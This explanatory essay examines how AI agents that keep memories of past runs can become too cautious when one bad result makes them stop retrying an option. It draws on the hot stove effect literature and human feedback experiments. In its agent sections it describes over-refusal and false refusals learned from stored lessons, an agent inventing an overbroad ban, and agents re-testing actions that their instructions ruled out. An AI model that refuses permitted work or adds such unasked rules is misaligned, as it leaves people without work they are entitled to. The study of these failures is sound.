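# How AI agents that learn from experience can become too cautious by never retrying what they avoid

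## What an agent that learns from experience does, and how avoidance can hide a mistake

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. At each step, the model reads the situation, picks an action such as clicking a link or running a command, and sees the result. Without a memory, the agent starts each task with no record of earlier ones and can repeat its mistakes. An *experience-learning agent* stores records or lessons from its past runs and uses them in later ones, usually without changing the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

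Learning from one's own results has a weakness that students of human and organisational learning described well before such agents existed. People go back to restaurants they liked and stay away from ones where they ate badly, to take the example in *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a survey chapter on the subject. Mostly this is sensible. But if the cook was ill on the one night a person came, that person will go on thinking badly of a good restaurant, because it would take another visit to change the opinion. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, gave the *hot stove effect* its name: options with bad early results get fewer further tries, so the learner corrects underestimates less often than overestimates. (The stove is Mark Twain's. In *Following the Equator* a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid never sits on one again, and never on a cold one either.)

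An agent with a memory can make the same error. Whether it does depends a good deal on how it writes and reads its notes.

### The memory loop

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, define the general scheme. After a run the agent has a trajectory τ, the sequence of what it saw and did, and some feedback r. It condenses the pair into a unit of experience E and puts E into an external memory M. When a new task x arrives, the agent retrieves a relevant part of the memory, M(x), and the model produces its output y from the task and the retrieved text together:

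y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here π_θ is the model with weights θ, which never change, so everything the agent learns is stored in its memory M. Some agents use a memory that developers filled once and then froze, while others keep writing to theirs during use. Only the second kind can use later experience to correct a wrong lesson.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early form of the loop. An actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model turns the score and the trajectory into a few sentences of advice, which the actor reads before trying again. The memory usually holds only one to three reflections, and the agent keeps retrying the same task, so newer reflections soon replace any bad advice.

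*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that carries lessons from one task to similar ones. Suppose a user wants the date of their first purchase on a shopping site. The system converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and uses it to find similar past tasks. By default, it retrieves only the closest match. It adds the lessons from that task to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first, and asks the model to discuss at each step whether to use them. After the agent finishes, the same underlying model reads the record of the agent's steps and judges the run a success or a failure, without being given the right answer. The paper lists the fact that this judge may make mistakes among the method's limitations.

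The model next gets one of two writing instructions, depending on the label. After a success, it explains why the run worked and writes down strategies worth reusing. After a failure, it looks for the cause and writes down lessons or ways to prevent a repeat. It produces at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The system appends these to the memory without merging or deleting anything. Ouyang and colleagues kept this step simple to isolate the effect of the lessons' content.

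*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reprints the failure instruction from the released code, with two declared changes of wording. The model must "first reflect and think why the trajectory failed", and should prefer concrete recovery procedures to abstract principles. As Nakayashiki points out, this presupposes that something about the run was at fault. The model gets the same instruction whether the agent blundered or made a sound choice that failed by bad luck. The released instruction also has the model state, in the description line, when *not* to use the lesson. But in the design as Ouyang and colleagues print it, the agent later sees only an item's title and content. If the released code keeps that template, the agent never sees the description line or the original trajectory, although the system keeps the trajectory on file.

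Other designs try to deal with bad luck when the model writes the lesson. The system in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) lets the model draw both success and failure lessons from the same run, whatever the outcome, and tells it not to write a failure lesson merely because a sound action got an unhelpful response. This is the right distinction, but it requires the model to know that the action was sound, which it may not know after a single failed try.

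Companies already offer agents that work this way. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, starts every session by loading notes that the model wrote for itself from a user's corrections and preferences. The notes only serve as context, so a developer who wants to block an action outright has to use a separate mechanism. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, which announces a related feature, lists an audit log that lets a developer trace a memory to the session it came from, and a way to roll the memory back. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) also describes "dreaming", a process that helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes.

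### One failure, one note

In an invented example, an agent publishes a new version of a company's website every week. It can use a direct deployment tool, which takes 5 minutes and works 95% of the time, or upload the files by hand, which takes 40 minutes and works 90% of the time. The agent doesn't know these success rates. In the first week it tries the direct tool, but a network fault interrupts the transfer, and the judge correctly labels the run a failure. The model then writes a *lesson*, a short text based on a past run that it will read before later runs: "Direct deployment is unreliable. Avoid it and upload the files manually."

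A week later the task comes up again. The agent retrieves the note, uploads by hand, and succeeds, so the model adds a second lesson recommending manual upload. After a year the memory holds dozens of lessons about uploading but still only one attempt at direct deployment, the one that failed in the first week. Direct deployment has become an *avoided option*, an action, tool or type of request that the agent has stopped choosing, or chooses less often, after a bad result. As long as the agent follows the note, it gets no evidence against it. Manual uploads sometimes fail too, and one of those failures might lead the agent to try direct deployment again. But the agent has no reason to retry it while uploading looks better than a tool that failed on its only try.

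Checking old notes against new results may not help here, and could even make things worse. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the results of later tasks as ready-made quality labels for stored memories. This works well for lessons of the form "do this". But if a note says to avoid direct deployment, every successful upload would count in the note's favour, even though it gives no information about direct deployment.

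If the agent instead overrates a tool, it will probably notice the mistake because it keeps using the tool. Suppose the direct tool works only half the time but happened to succeed in the first week. The agent writes a favorable lesson and uses the tool again every week. The chance that the tool works in all of the next five weeks is one in 32.

Each week, the agent in this example makes a *greedy choice*, meaning it takes the option with the highest current estimate. The alternative is *exploration*, which means choosing an option partly to learn about it and not only for its expected payoff. A greedy agent can stay mistaken about an option it avoids because of *selective feedback*, which is feedback only on the options it chooses. It can still discover its mistake if information reaches it another way, such as through the logs of a colleague's agent that uses the direct tool every day.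 Exploration can also correct the mistake, but Denrell and March noted that protections against rejecting good options too early make a learner more likely to persist with bad ones.

### The chain from a bad result to a lasting error

The example runs through four links, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest:

1. A bad result lowers the agent's estimate of an option.
2. The lower estimate reduces the number of times the agent tries the option.
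3. The estimate is wrong, and the error persists because the agent gathers too little new data on the option.
4. New data would correct the error.

The deployment agent is a language model, and its estimate of each tool is whatever its notes lead it to expect, rather than a stored number. An experimenter has to infer that estimate by asking the agent to rate the tools or by watching which ones it chooses. If choices are the only evidence, a drop in how often the agent tries a tool is also the only sign that its estimate fell.

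Any step in this chain can fail. A model may attribute a failure to chance and leave its estimate unchanged, or it may write a clear prohibition and then ignore it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes research agents that kept re-testing what their own instructions ruled out. One system trained a model for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times across several runs, although its instruction file said that this caused overfitting and that the agent should not test it again. The agents justified each repeat by saying that the context was different this time. A written prohibition therefore does not show that an agent tried the action less often. In this case the prohibition was right, so the extra trials were wasted. Xiong and colleagues describe the opposite tendency, in which agents follow retrieved records closely when the tasks are similar, so a study has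 to measure whether its agents follow their records or ignore them.

The error can persist even if the agent still retries the action sometimes. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that a learner who takes fewer samples after a poor start will, on average, end up with too low an estimate. This is relevant to products such as Claude Code, where a note makes an action less likely but doesn't forbid it.

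New data will correct an agent's avoidance of an option only if the option really is better than its record and the agent revises its view once it sees this. An agent that only adds to its memory may succeed with the direct tool, write a favourable lesson, and still keep retrieving the old warning. To show that new data leads to correction, someone has to get the agent to try the avoided option again, or show it the result it missed, and then see whether it returns to the option by itself.

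### Warranted and unwarranted caution

Avoiding something after one bad experience is often correct. Caution is *unwarranted* only when the avoided option has a higher true expected value, counting harms, than what the agent does instead.

Whether an agent is right to avoid a tool depends on how much harm the tool's failures do, as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose that one direct deployment in a hundred corrupts the customer database, and that the repair takes 100 hours of work. Each deployment then adds an average of one hour of repair work, which is more than the 35 minutes the tool saves. An agent that has this accident on its first try and never uses the tool again is doing the right thing, even though 99 retries in 100 would have left the database unharmed.

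The definition depends on the true value, which the agent cannot see, so an agent can reason well and still be too cautious. With one recorded failure and no successes, choosing the manual upload may be the best decision available that week, but it is still unwarranted caution. According to *The Hot Stove Effect*, even a rational algorithm can be subject to the bias.

An agent can also learn to avoid a type of request. For example, an agent might decline to export a customer list because the person asking has no permission, and store the lesson "decline requests to export customer data". If an account manager who is entitled to the list then asks for it, the agent may decline again, which would be a *false refusal*. A general tendency to decline harmless requests is called *over-refusal*. Selective feedback is inherent to over-refusal, because the agent never sees how carrying out a declined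 request would have gone. Zhao and colleagues find over-refusal in agents that store refusals, but they also find that records of harmless completed tasks make agents more willing to carry out harmful ones.

### Errors that look the same from outside

An agent may avoid a good tool because it has too little data, but three other faults produce the same behaviour, and they need different fixes.

An agent may draw too broad a lesson from a failure. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents play text games with hidden rules, including one in which the player combines ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 added a rule to its prompt against many other combinations, including one that would have succeeded. The agent had no record of those other combinations failing, so it could have found its mistake by rereading its records,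 without new trials. Li and colleagues argue for keeping raw histories because the original evidence stays available when an earlier conclusion needs revision. A tidying process like Anthropic's "dreaming" could in principle correct such a lesson too, but it could not correct the note about the deployment tool, because the only evidence there is one unlucky try. An overbroad lesson can also leave the agent with too little evidence, because it stops gathering data on everything the lesson tells it to avoid.

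A lesson can also go out of date. It was accurate when the agent wrote it, but someone has since repaired the tool or withdrawn the rule. A stored prohibition whose source has since been withdrawn or replaced is a *stale constraint*. Outdated experience does not always make an agent cautious. *Experience Rot* (2026) deals with agents that are misled, after a change, by their own earlier work on a task that had gone well. Checking the current version of the rule, or the tool's change log, may be enough to correct an outdated note. Where no such source exists, the agent can discover the change only by trying the tool again, which it won't do while it avoids the tool.

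Finally, the caution may come from training rather than memory. Developers train models to decline some requests and to hesitate before some actions. These habits are stored in the weights, so a model that has them avoids the option before it has had any bad result. One can check for this by running the same model on the same task with an empty memory. If it still avoids the option, the avoidance doesn't depend on the stored lesson, and deleting the lesson won't end it.

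## The hot stove effect worked out for a simple learner

The theory behind the hot stove effect assumes that a bad result lowers the learner's estimate of an option, and that the learner tries the option less often when that estimate is lower. Together, these assumptions lead to a lasting error. Even a learner that counts every result equally and has no dislike of risk can, on average, end up underestimating an option.

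### Where the idea comes from

Denrell and March argued that an organisation can come to avoid risk and novelty without anybody in it disliking either, though people usually put such reluctance down to character. Anyone who repeats what worked will drop some options whose early results were misleadingly bad. This happens most to risky options, whose results vary a lot, and to new ones. Denrell and March also found that the bias shrinks when learners adapt slowly or imprecisely, or recall their results less reliably, so giving an agent a better memory could strengthen it.

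In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Denrell applied the idea to impressions of people. In the model, the chance of meeting someone again depends on one's current impression of them, so bad first impressions last longer than good ones unless circumstances keep bringing the two people together. For example, a colleague at the next desk gets a second chance that someone in another building doesn't. Denrell uses this to explain why people think better of those near or similar to them, and worse of outsiders, without assuming that anyone interprets the evidence unfairly.

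*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), also by Denrell, is about a learner that chooses between a sure payoff and an uncertain one with the same average. The learner is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average payoff, so it has no reason to prefer either option. If the uncertain payoffs are spread symmetrically around their average, the learner may still come to prefer the sure payoff, even when it follows the best possible learning policy, and an observer would mistake this for a dislike of risk.

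Learning from experience can make an agent too bold about rare disasters as well as too timid about ordinary bad luck. Denrell also shows that learners can come to seek risk when the uncertain option has a negative skew, meaning that its result is usually slightly better than its average and occasionally much worse. The deployment tool that corrupts the customer database once in a hundred uses has this skew. An agent that deploys with it once a week has a 59% chance of getting through a year without the accident, and all that time its records make the tool look better than it is.

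A thesis by Feldman on how animals choose between food sources contains a version of the hot stove effect simple enough to check by hand. One feeder always gives the same reward. The other gives a large or a small reward with equal probability, and its average reward is the same as the first feeder's. Suppose a bird remembers only its last reward from the variable feeder, and picks this feeder on 80% of trials if that reward was large and on 20% if it was small. The bird picks the variable feeder on 32% of trials overall, rather than the 50% one might expect. Its memory changes only when it goes back, which takes 1.25 trials on average after a large reward but 5 after a small one. Since the two rewards are equally common, the bird averages two visits every 6.25 trials.

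Feldman derives the general rule, in which θ is the long-run share of choices that go to the variable option:

θ = 1 / Σᵢ (πᵢ / φᵢ)

Here i runs over the possible states of the learner's memory, πᵢ is the probability that the payoffs leave the memory in state i, and φᵢ is the chance of choosing the variable option in that state. The right-hand side is a harmonic mean, which small values pull down strongly. A memory that makes the learner very unlikely to return therefore lowers the result a lot, because the learner keeps that memory for a long time. If an experimenter forces the bird to visit the variable feeder on every other trial, that feeder's share of the free trials returns to 50%.

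### Two tries, then ten more or one

Earlier theory dealt with learners that avoid an option altogether after bad results. Denrell's 2024 paper covers the milder case of a learner that only samples the option less often. For example, a firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when too few of its preferred candidates accept.

In Denrell's worked example, the learner first tries an option twice. Each payoff is an independent draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two payoffs average above 0, the learner tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. It then averages all twelve or three payoffs. The option's true value is 0, but the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of final averages are negative.

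Suppose the first two payoffs average +1, so they sum to 2. The next ten payoffs have a true mean of 0, so they should add nothing on average, and the expected final average is 2/12, or 1/6. If the first two payoffs average −1 instead, the learner adds only one more payoff, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad luck of the same size are equally likely, but later payoffs dilute the good luck much more.

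Learners whose first average is positive start at 0.56 on average and end at 0.09. The others start at −0.56 and only get back to −0.38. Each group contains half the learners, so the final overall average is about −0.14. Most learners finish with a negative estimate because about 80% of those who start below zero are still there at the end, and 37% of those who start above zero have dropped below it.

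Denrell gives the general formula for this kind of policy:

E[x̄₂] = − [σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k / 2σ²)

- x̄₂ is the learner's final average, and E[x̄₂] is its expected value over many learners.
- σ is the standard deviation of a single payoff.
- k is the number of first tries.
- c is the level that the first average must exceed for the learner to take the larger second sample.
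- h and l are the sizes of the larger ("high") and smaller ("low") second samples.

The formula assumes the true mean is 0, so c also measures how far this cut-off is from the true mean. In the example, k = 2, h = 10, l = 1, c = 0 and σ = 1.

The result depends heavily on l, the number of tries after a bad start. The table shows the result for different values of l, with the rest of the example unchanged.

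| Tries after a bad start (l) | Expected final average | Share of final averages below the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.235 | 68.3% |
| 1 | −0.141 | 58.5% |
| 5 | −0.034 | 52.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | +0.021 | 48.2% |

(The exact share in the second row is 58.5%. Denrell's 58.7% is presumably a simulation result.)

One retry after a bad start removes 40% of the bias that total avoidance would cause, and five remove most of it. Extra tries after a *good* start don't help, and if h grows without limit while l stays at 1, the bias worsens toward −0.188. With 100 tries after a bad start and 1,000 after a good one, the bias is only −0.005. Denrell's remark that the bias disappears in the long run therefore holds only for learners that keep sampling after bad results too.

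More variable payoffs make the bias larger. With σ = 5, the expected final average is −0.705, five times as far below zero as with σ = 1. The share of learners who end below zero stays the same, because multiplying every payoff by five doesn't change the sign of any average. Raising the number of first tries, k, from 2 to 20 shrinks the bias to −0.025.

The size of the bias is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The cut-off c is easiest to understand as the value of whatever the learner would do instead. The bias is largest when c = 0, but the two options are then equally good, so a learner that tries this one less often loses nothing. Its belief is wrong, but its caution isn't unwarranted in the sense defined earlier. If the alternative has a value of −0.5, this option is the better one and the bias shrinks to −0.110. But 24% of learners get a first average below −0.5, and they do worse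 because they cut back on the better option.

### How general the result is

The effect extends beyond the normal distribution and simple two-way rule used in this example. Denrell proves that the expected final average is below the true mean for any payoff distribution if the learner always takes at least one more sample and takes more samples the higher its first average was.

The proof is short. Let u be the true mean, x̄₁ the first average, and n the number of later tries. In the final average, the first results have weight w = k/(k + n) and the later ones have the rest. Since the later results average u, whatever came before them,

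E[x̄₂] = u + Cov(x̄₁, w)

where Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to be low while the other is high. If good starts lead to more tries, then w is low exactly when x̄₁ is high, so the covariance is negative and the estimate comes out too low. (Denrell's appendix leaves out a factor of k in the covariance, but this doesn't affect its sign.)

If bad results instead lead to more tries, the covariance is positive and the learner overestimates the option. This could well happen with agents, for example when a programming agent reruns a failing command several times but runs a successful one only once. To predict whether an agent will overestimate or underestimate an option, one has to know how it reacts to failure.

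Two further theorems extend the result. If the payoff distribution is symmetric with a single peak, most learners finish below the true mean, so the negative average isn't the work of a few extreme cases. The bias also appears in learners that give recent payoffs more weight. These learners update their estimate z after each payoff x by the rule

z_new = (1 − b) z_old + b x

where b is the weight of the newest payoff.

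For learners that keep choosing, though, the bias lasts longer when they give recent results more weight. Feldman describes computer simulations that March published in 1996. Learners that averaged their whole history avoided the risky option at first but eventually became indifferent between it and the safe one. Those that gave recent results more weight avoided the risky option throughout, because they discounted the older evidence that would have offset a new run of bad luck.

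The same asymmetry arises in adaptive clinical trials, where researchers assign more patients to whichever treatment is doing best so far. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) shows that the plain average understates the treatments' true effects, because a treatment with an unlucky start gets few further patients. The paper extends the result to Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores on purpose, so some exploration is not enough to remove the bias.

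But the plain average can also come out too high. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) distinguishes between choosing what to sample, when to stop, and which option to report on. Sampling an option more when it looks good pushes its average down, while stopping when the results look good or picking out the option that looks best pushes the average up. An agent with a memory may do all three. If it tests three tools, stops as soon as one does well, and writes a lesson recommending that tool, the lesson probably overrates it.

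### A learner that allows for how little it knows

The learner in these examples ignores the size of its sample, even though an average of three payoffs is less reliable than an average of twelve. This might explain its error, so Denrell repeats the exercise with a Bayesian learner, which starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over how good the option might be, and revises it by the rules of probability. Each learner now faces a different option, whose true mean comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner knows this distribution.

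Over all learners, the beliefs are right on average. Their mean is 0, the same as the prior mean, no matter how each learner decides how many samples to take. This is because a learner that expected further results to lower its belief on average should lower it now. Its expected future belief must therefore equal its current one, however many more samples it is about to take.

Even so, most of these learners finish with a belief below 0. In 10 million simulations with the same sampling rule as before, Denrell found that 53.4% of beliefs were negative when the noise in the payoffs had a variance of 1, and 57.7% when it had a variance of 5. Yet all of these learners use the correct assumption that only half of all options have a negative mean.

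These findings are compatible because the distribution of beliefs is lopsided. If six learners out of ten believe their option is worth −2 and the other four believe it is worth +3, most beliefs are below zero but the average is zero. The optimists in Denrell's simulation have twelve results and can be confident that their option is very good. The pessimists have only three, so their beliefs stay closer to the prior.

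When Denrell describes most learners as underestimating the option, he means that their estimates are below the mean of the prior, not necessarily below the true value of the option each learner faced. A Bayesian learner in this set-up is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate its own option, because after any set of results its estimate is the midpoint of a symmetric distribution over the possible true values.

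The asymmetry returns among learners who all try the same option. If the option's true mean is 0 and its payoff variance is 1, Bayesian learners' beliefs average about −0.10, compared with −0.14 for learners who simply average their results. Allowing for sample size therefore removes only about a third of the bias. The errors cancel out over the whole population because Bayesian learners underrate very good options and overrate very bad ones. In Denrell's example, an option has a true mean of 5, but after a single observation with a variance of 1, the learner's expected belief is only 2.5.

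A company that runs many copies of an agent with the same tool is dealing with one fixed option, so it doesn't help much that errors about other tools elsewhere would cancel out the copies' errors about this one.

### When stopping is the right decision

A critic could argue that the learner has done nothing wrong. Trying a doubtful option risks a poor result, so at some point it is sensible to stop, even though the learner's estimate of that option may be mistaken. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, analysed a seller who can find out how many customers will buy at a given price only by charging it. The seller is like a gambler choosing between two slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts. Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy may still settle permanently on the wrong price.

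In an invented example, a shop earns a reliable €5 per customer at its low price. At the high price, each sale brings in €10. Demand at that price is either strong, so that 80% of customers buy and the shop averages €8 per customer, or weak, so that 20% buy and it averages €2. The owner thinks the two are equally likely. After each customer, the shop has a 30% chance of closing for good.

The owner tries the high price, and the first customer walks out. The probability of strong demand is now 20%, so another try at the high price would bring in €3.20 on average, €1.80 less than the low price would. Suppose, generously, that this one try would show for certain whether demand is strong. If it is, the owner would gain €3 on every later customer, or €7 in total after allowing for the risk of closing. With a 20% chance of strong demand, the information is worth €1.40, less than the €1.80 it costs,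 so the owner should go back to the low price and stay there.

If demand is strong, at least one owner in five makes this mistake and never finds out. The owners' beliefs are still accurate. Each owner who gives up after one refusal believes there is a 20% chance that the high price would have been better, and for 20% of these owners it would have been.

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Francetich and Kreps (2023) point out in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* that if a learner values future rewards less than present ones, and trying one option gives no information about the others, even the optimal strategy always has some chance of settling on the worse option.

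Learners can make systematic errors even when they understand how their own choices have shaped their experience. Many explanations of prejudice through selective experience assume that people are naive about this, but in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011), Le Mens and Denrell prove that the assumption is unnecessary. They rework Denrell's 2005 model with learners that process their information perfectly and know how their sample arose. Systematic patterns of error remain as long as the search is "interested", meaning that the learner cares about the results it gets while searching and isn't sampling only to find out the truth. In such a model it can even be rational to favour options merely because information about them is easier to get.

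In this literature, "bias" describes a pattern in the errors of many learners and doesn't imply that any one of them reasoned badly. Telling a learner to think harder about the same evidence therefore isn't enough to correct it.

The critic is right that some uncorrected errors are worth accepting, but whether stopping is optimal depends on how much a failed retry would lose and how many chances remain to benefit from a successful one. If the chance of closing after each customer were 10% instead of 30%, the owner ought to try the high price again after the first refusal. Similarly, an agent that will do the same job every week for years has more to gain from a retry than one that will do it twice, but a note such as "avoid direct deployment" doesn't reflect this difference. Weighing such a retry against its risks is a separate problem.

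### What the model predicts for an agent with a memory

For the deployment agent in the earlier example, the model predicts a lasting error in a minority of cases. The direct tool works 95% of the time and the agent writes its first lesson after a single run, so about one agent in 20 starts with a failure. The other 19 start with a success and have no reason to avoid the tool. If the tool worked only 60% of the time, 40% of agents would start with a failure. If the agent waited for three runs before writing anything, a tool that works 95% of the time would have a one in 8,000 chance of failing all three.

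The model also predicts that a note against a tool does more damage when the tool's results are erratic. The note should do less damage when the agent has to use the tool anyway, for example because a user insists on it. In *Information Sampling, Judgment, and the Environment*, Denrell, Karaman and colleagues describe how social settings that expose people to options they avoid can lead them to evaluate those options more positively, though this depends on the circumstances.

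How the agent retrieves its notes affects whether the error fades. An agent that weighs all its records of a tool together resembles the learner that averages its whole history. By default, ReasoningBank retrieves only the closest matching past task. This makes it more like Feldman's bird, which remembers only one reward, except that ReasoningBank selects a record by similarity instead of date. One old failure that closely matches the current task could then outweigh any number of later successes on tasks that match it less well.

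Testing the model requires running many copies of an agent with tools whose true success rates are known. The model describes averages over learners, so a single agent that avoids a good tool is consistent with it but doesn't confirm it.

The model may also fit such agents poorly. It assumes that the learner has a numerical estimate and updates it correctly with each result. The note "Direct deployment is unreliable" contains no number and doesn't mention that it is based on one try. An agent that reads the note next to a later success might settle on a view between the two, trust the newer entry, or trust whichever is worded more firmly. The error will disappear faster than Denrell's formula implies if the agent gives a single success too much weight, but it might persist even after ten successes if the agent treats the warning as a rule.

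The assumption that payoffs are independent is doubtful too. If failures come from network faults that last all afternoon, three attempts in a row will fail together, so the chance that all three fail is closer to one in 20 than to one in 8,000. An agent that retries a tool immediately may get little more information from several results than from one, yet become more confident in its mistake.

Finally, the model assumes a *stable world*, in which an option's true value never changes. If values change, an old failure becomes less informative with time, and a learner that expects change has more reason to retry the option. People may do something like this. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert let the payoffs change over time, and the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk, contrary to the hot stove effect. Language models may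 be less flexible. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave models repeated choices between two options whose payoffs switched from time to time, and found that the models adapted rigidly.

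## Experiments with people who do or do not see the results of options they avoid

In Denrell's models, an underestimate lasts because the learner gets too few results from the option it avoids. Psychologists can test this by supplying the missing results. One group gets selective feedback and sees only the results of the options it chooses, while another gets *full feedback* and also sees what each rejected option would have brought. If the second group makes fewer mistakes about the options it rejects, the missing results were at least part of the problem.

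### Strangers who would have shared

Fetchenhauer and Dunning ran such a test in *Why So Cynical?* (2010), using a game about trust. The numbers here come from PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, a psychologist's summary of the study. The 120 participants watched short videos of 56 strangers and decided for each one whether to keep €7.50 or hand it over. Any money they handed over grew to €30, and the stranger either shared it equally or kept it all. Trusting strangers therefore pays on average if more than half of them share. 80% of them did, which made trust worth €12 on average, but participants expected only 52% to share.

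In an experiment that Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues describe in *Trust as a personal resource*, participants watched videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one. One group learned a stranger's decision only after trusting that person, a second learned it every time, and a third never did. Participants estimated the share of trustworthy strangers before and after the videos. The second group's estimate rose to 71%, while the other two groups did not notice that they had been too sceptical. The later account describes the second group's bias as having "vanished", but 71% is still nine points below the true share, and the original abstract mentions only reduced cynicism.

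The group with selective feedback learned surprisingly little. Suppose a participant trusted 28 of the 56 strangers. About 22 of those would have shared, and a success rate near 80% should raise an estimate of 52%. Perhaps participants credited their own ability to spot honest faces, and so inferred little about the rest from good results with the people they trusted. Or people may remember an unseen result as if what they expected had happened. A participant who counted all 28 rejected strangers as cheats would arrive at 22 out of 56, or 39%. Either habit would let an error persist even in someone with plenty of good results.

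The experiment doesn't show where the pessimism came from, or that a bad experience caused it, since participants were already pessimistic before the first video. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions a rival explanation, error management theory, according to which people underestimate others because it is "better safe than sorry". That might explain why people start out sceptical, but not why full feedback changed their minds, since the stakes were the same in all three groups. The study is therefore good evidence that an existing error can survive selective feedback and shrink under full feedback.

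### Good beans that players took for bad ones

Fetchenhauer and Dunning's participants already had a lifetime of experience with strangers. Fazio, Eiser and Shook, in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), avoided this problem by using objects that participants had no prior opinions about. In their computer game, players saw beans that differed in shape and number of speckles. Some kinds always added 10 points and others always took 10 away, and no simple rule separated them. Players saw 36 beans three times each and learned a bean's value only if they accepted it. Afterwards they sorted beans into good and bad without feedback.

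In the first experiment, 88 students classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. Each bean always had the same effect, so bad luck can't explain the difference. Players mixed up similar beans, and they saw a bean's effect only if they accepted it. Feedback therefore corrected them when they took a bad bean for a good one, but not when they avoided a good bean they thought was bad.

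The second experiment, with 208 students, compared selective and full feedback. Players with selective feedback again knew the bad beans much better than the good ones, while those with full feedback knew both equally well. Overall, the two groups' judgements matched the beans' true values about equally closely, so full feedback mainly changed which mistakes people made.

Full feedback also did not weaken players' bias toward calling new beans bad. Some of the new beans in the test were exactly as close to a known good bean as to a known bad one, and players called about 57% of these bad.

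Two further experiments changed how often players accepted beans. In one, some players gained 10 points for a good bean and lost 2 for a bad one, while others gained 2 and lost 10. The first group accepted 73% of beans and the second 63%, and the first group had a smaller gap between its knowledge of good and bad beans. In the other experiment, players solved mazes between rounds. Those who helped a mouse reach cheese accepted more beans than those who helped it escape a hawk, and their gap was also smaller. In both experiments, the number of beans a player accepted statistically accounted for most or all of the effect that the points or mazes had on the gap.

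The last experiment is the closest to an agent reading a stored lesson. Before playing, 75 students read a handwritten tip, supposedly from an earlier player who had done very well. It said either to eat round beans with few speckles or to avoid them, and for some players it was false. A second note, supposedly from someone who had followed the tip and also done well, confirmed it. In much the same way, the deployment agent's successful manual uploads seem to confirm its warning about the direct tool.

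Players who had wrongly read that the beans were good learned quickly, and by the fourth encounter they avoided them as often as players who had read a true warning. Players who had wrongly read that the beans were bad accepted them less often from the start, and the difference hardly changed over 15 encounters. At the end, they were the only group that did badly on these beans. Their lower expectation led to fewer tries, so the error lasted. The expectation came from somebody else's note, though, so the experiment did not include the first step, in which a bad result lowers the expectation.

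People also have to believe such a warning for it to have an effect. In an earlier version with a milder tip and no confirming note, the tip had no effect overall. About half the players acted on it at first, and only they showed the same pattern.

### How a wrong rule protects itself

A mistake about one bean affects only that bean, but a mistaken rule can exclude a whole class of good options, as when the agent in Li and colleagues' gem game banned many combinations after one had failed. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) study what they call a *learning trap*, a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience.

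An earlier conference paper, Rich and Gureckis's *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015), describes a version of the task. Participants play beekeepers and meet 16 kinds of cartoon bee, which differ in legs, body pattern, wings and antennae. Harvesting honey from a friendly hive earns 2 cents, and harvesting from a dangerous one loses 10. Only two of the four features matter, and a bee is dangerous only if it has a particular combination of them, such as two legs and double wings. Four of the 16 kinds are therefore dangerous.

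A beekeeper who gets stung may conclude that all two-legged bees are dangerous. Avoiding them prevents further stings, but it also means missing a third of the friendly hives, those whose bees have two legs and single wings. While the beekeeper stays away from these hives, they get no evidence that the rule is wrong.

Trying two-legged bees again might not be enough to correct the mistake unless the beekeeper also notices their wings. If the beekeeper went back to them at random and still ignored the wings, half the visits would end in a sting, and the average result would be a loss of 4 cents. A beekeeper who looks only at legs would take this as confirmation that two-legged bees are best avoided.

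Rich and Gureckis recruited 101 people online and gave each 64 learning trials. In a later test without feedback, people who had received full feedback chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who had received selective feedback. To check whether the selective-feedback group was just guessing more, Rich and Gureckis measured how well each person's choices fitted a rule based on one relevant feature. The fit was 83% with selective feedback and 74% with full feedback. A player who followed the true rule perfectly would score 75% on this measure, because the two rules agree about 12 of the 16 bees. The selective group's extra errors therefore followed a pattern, with people repeatedly avoiding the same good hives.

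In the first 16 trials, people who saw results only when they harvested did so more often than people with full feedback, apparently because harvesting was their only way to learn. Despite this early exploration, they later settled on too simple a rule.

Even with full feedback, many people did not learn which features mattered. This is what we should expect if people explore too little because they neglect a relevant feature, which is how discussion slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) describe the finding of the 2018 work. In the 2015 study, only 40.4% of the full-feedback group named the right pair of features, compared with 22.9% of the selective group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The full-feedback group didn't earn significantly more either, partly because a few of its members harvested from nearly every hive and kept getting stung.

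FORRT's online record of replications lists two successful repeats of the basic result in *The limits of learning* (2018). In one of them, the feedback groups differed somewhat less in how closely people followed a one-feature rule, by 0.46 standard deviations compared with 0.60 in the original.

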